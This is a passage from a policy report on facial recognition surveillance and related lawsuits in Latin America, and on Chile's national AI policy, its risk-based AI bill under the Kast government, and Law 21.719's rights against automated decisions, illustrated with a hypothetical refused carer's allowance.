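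AlSur updated the survey in late 2024 and early 2025. Its researchers told Brodersen that they rechecked the original 38 systems and added 45, for a total of 83 in 15 countries. The update covered more countries and kept the older systems in the count, so the higher total doesn't mean that facial recognition has more than doubled. Chile had the most active systems, followed by Brazil. The researchers did not name a "most watched" country, and a count of projects can't show which country is watched most, since a project may have anywhere from two cameras to two thousand.

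Some of the systems are used to catch small-scale fare misuse rather than crime. Garay describes one on the Valparaíso metro that checked whether students and older people were lending out their reduced-fare cards. He found no estimate of what the lending or the cameras cost. The 2021 survey lists a similar scheme, covering the same metro and Santiago's buses, as never put into use, so it is uncertain how far the project got. In São Paulo, cameras on public transport led to more than 300,000 travel cards being blocked in two years.

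### What happened in court

Derechos Digitales publicly argued that Mall Plaza's system was illegal but does not appear to have challenged a Chilean facial recognition system in court. Groups in other countries have brought the important lawsuits.

The best-known case is in Buenos Aires, where police used live facial recognition between 2019 and 2022 to check passers-by against the national fugitive database, according to the London think tank Chatham House. ODIA, an Argentine group of lawyers and technologists, sued the city, and a court ordered it to switch the system off. ODIA's Tomás Pomar told EFF that the lack of transparency was a key reason for the order. Even after the ruling, the manufacturer refused to disclose the system's datasets. The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, while several Argentine provinces and towns were starting or expanding similar projects.

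Brazilian courts also stopped two systems connected with São Paulo's metro. TEDIC's *Not with my face* describes three lawsuits in Paraguay, one from 2018 and two from 2023, that sought only information about the state's cameras. All three failed, the first on grounds of national security. Litigation can work, but campaigners in Paraguay can hardly prove that a system is disproportionate if the courts won't let them find out how it operates.

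### Do the cameras make people safer?

The police have a serious argument for facial recognition, because a fugitive may walk through the same station every day and no officer can memorise thousands of wanted faces. According to Chatham House, when Buenos Aires introduced its system, the deputy mayor said it would help the police work more efficiently, and the transport minister said it would make passengers feel safer. In the worked example above, the cameras find 18 wanted people in a day. If some of them are violent, a short identity check for 100 innocent passengers may seem justified.

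Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote AlSur's update, rejected that trade-off in her interview with Brodersen. She argued that these systems violate inter-American standards of necessity and proportionality because they scan everyone to find a few people. She wants a ban on facial recognition surveillance in public spaces, and says police could use targeted investigations, court-approved measures or ordinary cameras instead. She is right that these alternatives intrude on fewer people. She also called facial recognition inefficient, but gave no figures comparing it with the alternatives, and it may well catch some people they would miss.

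The stronger objection is that a system that works well can also be used for other purposes. Javier Milei's government proposed using biometric technology to identify protesters in Argentina and cut off their welfare benefits. In a joint submission, CELS, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre (2025) warned that governments could use facial recognition bought for public safety in counter-terrorism, while new laws in the region were allowing almost any technology to be used for that purpose. Balla (2026), in *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape*, adds that people stop questioning the cameras once cameras are common on transport and in football stadiums.

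Strict safeguards, such as requiring a judge's permission for each search, might prevent such abuse. Chatham House takes that option seriously but acknowledges the case for a ban where institutions are weak. Brazil's wiretapping law has been praised for meeting international standards, yet the security forces obtain permits easily and often. Derechos Digitales' campaign slogan in *Facial recognition* is "facial recognition doesn't protect us, it harms us".

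Chile's police had put crime-prediction software into 58 stations by the time of Buschman's study, which found that flawed data could exaggerate crime in some neighbourhoods and lead police to send more patrols there. Only internal audits checked the system, and they tested whether it met its own prediction targets, not whether it was useful.

In October 2026, Lara spoke in the AI session of a ParlAmericas meeting on organised crime and violence. The session covered how AI could help prevent and investigate crime, as well as its risks. Derechos Digitales reports warnings about disproportionate surveillance but does not mention facial recognition. It also does not mention a ban, either in that account or in its summary of his 2025 podcast interview, which did cover the cameras, so it is unclear whether he would accept limited police use of facial recognition under strict safeguards.

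## What do Lara and Derechos Digitales say about Chile's AI policy, AI bill and data law?

Chile has three measures that could limit public-sector algorithms and facial recognition. The National AI Policy, adopted in 2021 and updated in 2024, is a government strategy that creates no enforceable rights. The AI bill would create binding duties, but it is still in the Senate. Law 21.719, the 2024 personal data protection law, gives people rights over automated decisions, but it does not take effect until October 2027.

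Derechos Digitales criticised a draft of Chile's AI policy in detail and has written about data protection. Lara does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI bill.

### The first AI policy

President Piñera asked the science ministry for an AI policy in 2019, after officials found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in public services. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) describes how the ministry wrote it. Twelve experts helped with the first draft, more than 1,300 people answered an open call for ideas, and 400 joined regional meetings. When the ministry published a draft in December 2020, 209 people and organisations sent comments.

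The policy runs for ten years and has three parts, which the ministry calls axes. The first covers what AI needs, such as trained people, computers and data. The second covers research and adoption, and the third covers ethics and governance. The ministry hoped AI would speed up economic growth, but it admitted that public bodies bought systems they did not understand, and that such mistakes could do more damage in government than in business. It promised training, better purchasing rules and a regularly updated national census of AI in government.

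Derechos Digitales set out its objections to the draft in *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. The text is undated, but it describes the consultation as having just ended, so it probably comes from early 2021. It names no author and lists Lara and his colleague Patricio Velasco only as contacts.

Derechos Digitales mainly objected that the ministry had relied on ethics where it should have relied on law. It argued that ethics principles lack the universal agreement behind human rights, and that Chile had already accepted human rights obligations that apply to technology. It wanted the ministry to move legal rules from the third axis to the first. On this view, a hospital should have a legal basis for a diagnostic system before running it, just as it needs computers and data.

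The organisation also found the promised actions too vague. One "priority action" was to promote "multiple initiatives", with no indication of what anyone would do. The organisation asked for each action to have a responsible body and a deadline, as in Chile's open government plans.

Derechos Digitales also thought the ministry was too optimistic about AI, because the draft encouraged new projects without first establishing what Chile already had and what it needed. The draft presented Alerta Niñez, a system that scored children, as a success. Derechos Digitales doubted that the system counted as AI. One of its best points was that nobody had published an evaluation that could support the claim of success.

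Its last complaint was about the consultation's online form, which allowed 1,500 characters per comment and asked people to rate their agreement with each principle on a scale. Someone who liked the idea of "inclusive AI" but rejected the ministry's version of it had no suitable option on that scale.

The Ministerio de Ciencia responded to participants with a report explaining how it had used their contributions and why it had accepted them. The ministry's later update of the policy is a better test of whether the criticisms had any effect.

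### What the 2024 update changed

Gabriel Boric's government revised the policy after generative AI arrived. More than 300 people took part in workshops that used UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI, and 640 answered an online consultation in early 2024. The table compares the organisation's criticisms of the draft with the final text in Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).

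| What Derechos Digitales wanted | What the 2024 update did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights at the centre | Called for a full regulatory framework that respects fundamental rights | Partly |
| Law among the preconditions for AI projects | Kept regulation in the third axis, beside ethics | No |
| Gender as a theme of the whole policy | Added a separate section on gender equality | Partly |
| A responsible body and a deadline for each action | Left the details to a later action plan | Not in the policy |
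| A proper diagnosis of AI in Chile | Added UNESCO and regional findings, but admitted that reliable data on AI use were scarce | Partly |
| No praise for Alerta Niñez without a public evaluation | Did not mention it, but still planned to publicise the state's successes | Partly |

The commitment to regulation was the biggest gain, because the government sent Congress an AI bill within a month of approving the update. Derechos Digitales had asked for something similar three years earlier, but so had others by then, and the ministry gives generative AI and the UNESCO assessment as reasons for the update, so it is hard to know how much the organisation's comments contributed.

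The action plan partly met the demand for clear responsibilities. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024) reported more than 100 promised actions at the launch. CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a set of slides on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's website, put the total at 177 initiatives involving 14 ministries. Neither figure shows how much of the plan the government completed.

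The 2021 policy promised indicators for AI in science, the economy and the state, and the state indicators were to include the census. The 2024 update lists only the indicators for science and the economy, which is a step backward. The government may have meant to count state systems another way, since a December 2023 circular on responsible AI use was also supposed to give a preliminary measure of how widely public bodies had adopted AI. But a census would have given groups like Derechos Digitales a list of systems to investigate, and they now have to find many of them through information requests.

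### What would the AI bill do?

The AI bill combines two proposals. Members of Congress introduced the first in April 2023, and Boric's government introduced the second in May 2024. The text of the first, which Diario Constitucional (2024) published, is based on the European AI regulation. It wrongly describes that regulation as adopted in 2021, when it was still a proposal that the EU would negotiate for another three years.

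The presidential message that opens Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) explains the approach. The bill is risk-based, with four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** the bill bans the use.
- **High risk:** the use is legal but carries the heaviest duties. Software that marks school exams is a likely example.
- **Limited risk:** lighter duties apply, for instance to a shop's customer service chatbot.
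- **No evident risk:** the lightest rules apply, as they might to an app that suggests recipes.

The message describes several uses the government considered dangerous enough to ban. They include manipulating people without their awareness and exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause harm. A gambling app that detected when addicts were at their weakest and then offered them credit might do both. The list also includes general social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from their bodies, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Another is the use of software that claims to read emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools.

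The bill's exceptions for remote biometric identification matter as much as its ban. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), the bill prohibits real-time recognition in public spaces except in very limited circumstances. The EU's AI Act, on which the bill draws, lets police use it to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to stop an imminent attack and to find suspects in serious crimes. If Chile's exceptions were similar but had weak controls, a city could leave its cameras scanning all day to look for a kidnapper. Because the ban covers only real-time recognition, police could also film a protest and identify the marchers a week later.

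The bill would also set up an authority to supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean accounting unit that the government adjusts for inflation. BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026) showed a value of 72,151 pesos per UTM in late October. At that value, the maximum fine is about 1.44 billion pesos, or $1.5 million, which would ruin a start-up but have little effect on a large technology company.

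The rules would apply to those based in Chile who supply, use, import or distribute AI systems. To help innovators, the 2024 version let public bodies run testing sandboxes, in which developers could avoid administrative penalties if they followed an agreed plan. It also included support for smaller firms.

### The objections

Derechos Digitales' views on the bill have to be inferred from its other work. It would probably welcome binding duties, since it criticised the draft policy for relying on ethics. It would probably oppose broad exceptions for live facial recognition, because it campaigns against the technology. It is unclear whether Lara thinks four risk levels are a good way to protect rights.

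Three academics at Chile's Catholic University, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), make the most detailed criticism of the bill in *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*. They argue that it has good ethical aims but doesn't account for how modern AI works. The same general-purpose model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, so they think it makes little sense to assign risk levels in advance. They would drop the risk categories, apply technical standards to how developers build models, and leave specific uses to the rules for each sector. For example, health regulators would deal with AI in hospitals, and financial regulators with AI in banks.

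The academics use a European threshold to show how quickly fixed categories become outdated. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. They write that no model had reached that level in 2024 but that most new ones would in 2025. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023, which makes the threshold look even more dated.

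Their argument works better against rules for developers than against rules for users. The company that trains a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, but a ministry that ranks benefit claimants with the model knows what it is using it for. The bill classifies uses. Sector rules would also leave gaps, because no specialist regulator checks every welfare office or town hall.

According to Amunátegui and colleagues, Amazon made a related complaint, telling the Chamber of Deputies' committee that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad and that the bill might overlap with existing law. Amazon sells AI services and would have to comply, so it has an interest in narrower definitions. But Chile's Transparency Council, a public body without that commercial interest, also warned about overlaps.

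Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, Gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported at the bill's launch that Boric's government meant it to protect citizens and make the market more agile. The government then amended it five times in the Chamber, where the committee heard from more than 35 people and organisations. By the time the bill reached the Senate, it had shrunk from 32 permanent articles to 18. Shorter laws are easier to follow, but a cut of that size can also remove duties that protect people.

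### A new government changes direction

The Chamber passed the bill in October 2025. José Antonio Kast then became president, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, decided to replace it through a *substitute amendment* (indicación sustitutiva), which replaces a bill's entire text but keeps its place in Congress. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that she considered Boric's bill "incongruous" and wanted to learn from the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

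By October she planned a more flexible law with no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She called the choice between innovation and safety a false one, and warned that a country that only watches AI develop becomes a "passenger". She has a point about the choice, since people are more willing to use technology they trust. But dropping the categories removes the simplest way to decide which systems need the most checking. Experts quoted in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

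Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages the government's business in Congress had all objected to the amendment. One objection concerned a tax break that would reduce government revenue by letting technology firms write off the full cost of their investments early.

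The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the amendment, but it did not arrive. In early November the committee unanimously approved the existing bill "in general", which sent it to the full Senate. Such a vote means only that senators agree there should be a law on the subject, so those who dislike the risk levels could support the bill and still vote to remove them later.

The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, and CNN Chile reported that the science ministry was expected to present its proposal by then. It is not yet clear whether the ministry did so, or whether the final text kept the tax break. We won't know what would replace the risk levels until the proposal is public.

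### What the data protection law adds

Law 21.719 also creates a data protection agency. Article 8 bis of the law gives people the right to object to decisions based on automated processing of their personal data, including profiling, and not to be subject to them. The right applies when a decision has legal effects on someone or significantly affects them in another way, so it would cover a refused mortgage but not a bad film recommendation.

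There are three exceptions. An organisation may make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has expressly consented in advance, or if a law allows them and provides safeguards. Even then, it must tell the person about the processing, explain the decision, involve a human, let the person give their side and review the decision if they ask.

The consent exception could be the weakest. People who need something badly will often agree to whatever terms are required, and the Alerta Niñez consent form left out the fact that a computer would score families' children. The duties that still apply under the exceptions are therefore very important.

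Derechos Digitales sees data protection as a practical way to regulate AI. In *Protección de datos* (2026), a Derechos Digitales column, Juan Manuel García argues that data protection laws can apply to AI without mentioning it, because so many systems depend on personal data. His examples include software that analyses customer complaints and algorithms that help companies hire. He is right about those cases, but the approach has limits, because a system that decides which streets police patrol may treat a poor neighbourhood unfairly without using data about identifiable people. Lara's own view of Article 8 bis is unclear.

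The law was due to take effect in December 2026, but the date has moved to 15 October 2027. The extra ten months may give the new agency time to hire staff and public bodies time to find out which of their systems make decisions about people. Until then, public bodies can keep using those systems without meeting the new duties.

### A refused benefit

Suppose Rosa, who looks after her disabled brother in Temuco, applies for a state allowance for carers. A ministry's software scores her household using government records. One record still includes the wages of a son who moved out two years ago, so the software scores the family as too well off and rejects her application.

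The National AI Policy calls for AI systems that people can understand, and for users to know how a system reached its result. Rosa could quote this in a letter of complaint, but the ministry could ignore it.

The AI bill might help Rosa indirectly. If it became law in its current form and the authority treated the software as high-risk, the ministry would have extra duties, and auditors might find that the records were out of date. The ban on social scoring probably wouldn't apply, because the software assesses her income for one benefit instead of judging her behaviour in general. A fine for a violation wouldn't pay her allowance. If Lincolao's amendment replaced the bill, even the high-risk duties might disappear.

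Law 21.719 offers her the most. She could ask why the software had rejected her, explain that her son had left, and have an official review the decision. The ministry might argue that another law allowed it to automate the decision, but it would still have to give her the explanation and the review. It might also argue that the decision was not automated because an official had approved the refusal. The agency or a court might then have to settle whether that official had really looked at her case.

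If the rejection arrives before 15 October 2027, Rosa can't use Article 8 bis. She can file an ordinary appeal against the ministry's decision, but she may not know that a score was the reason for it, or that the score resulted from her son's old wages.
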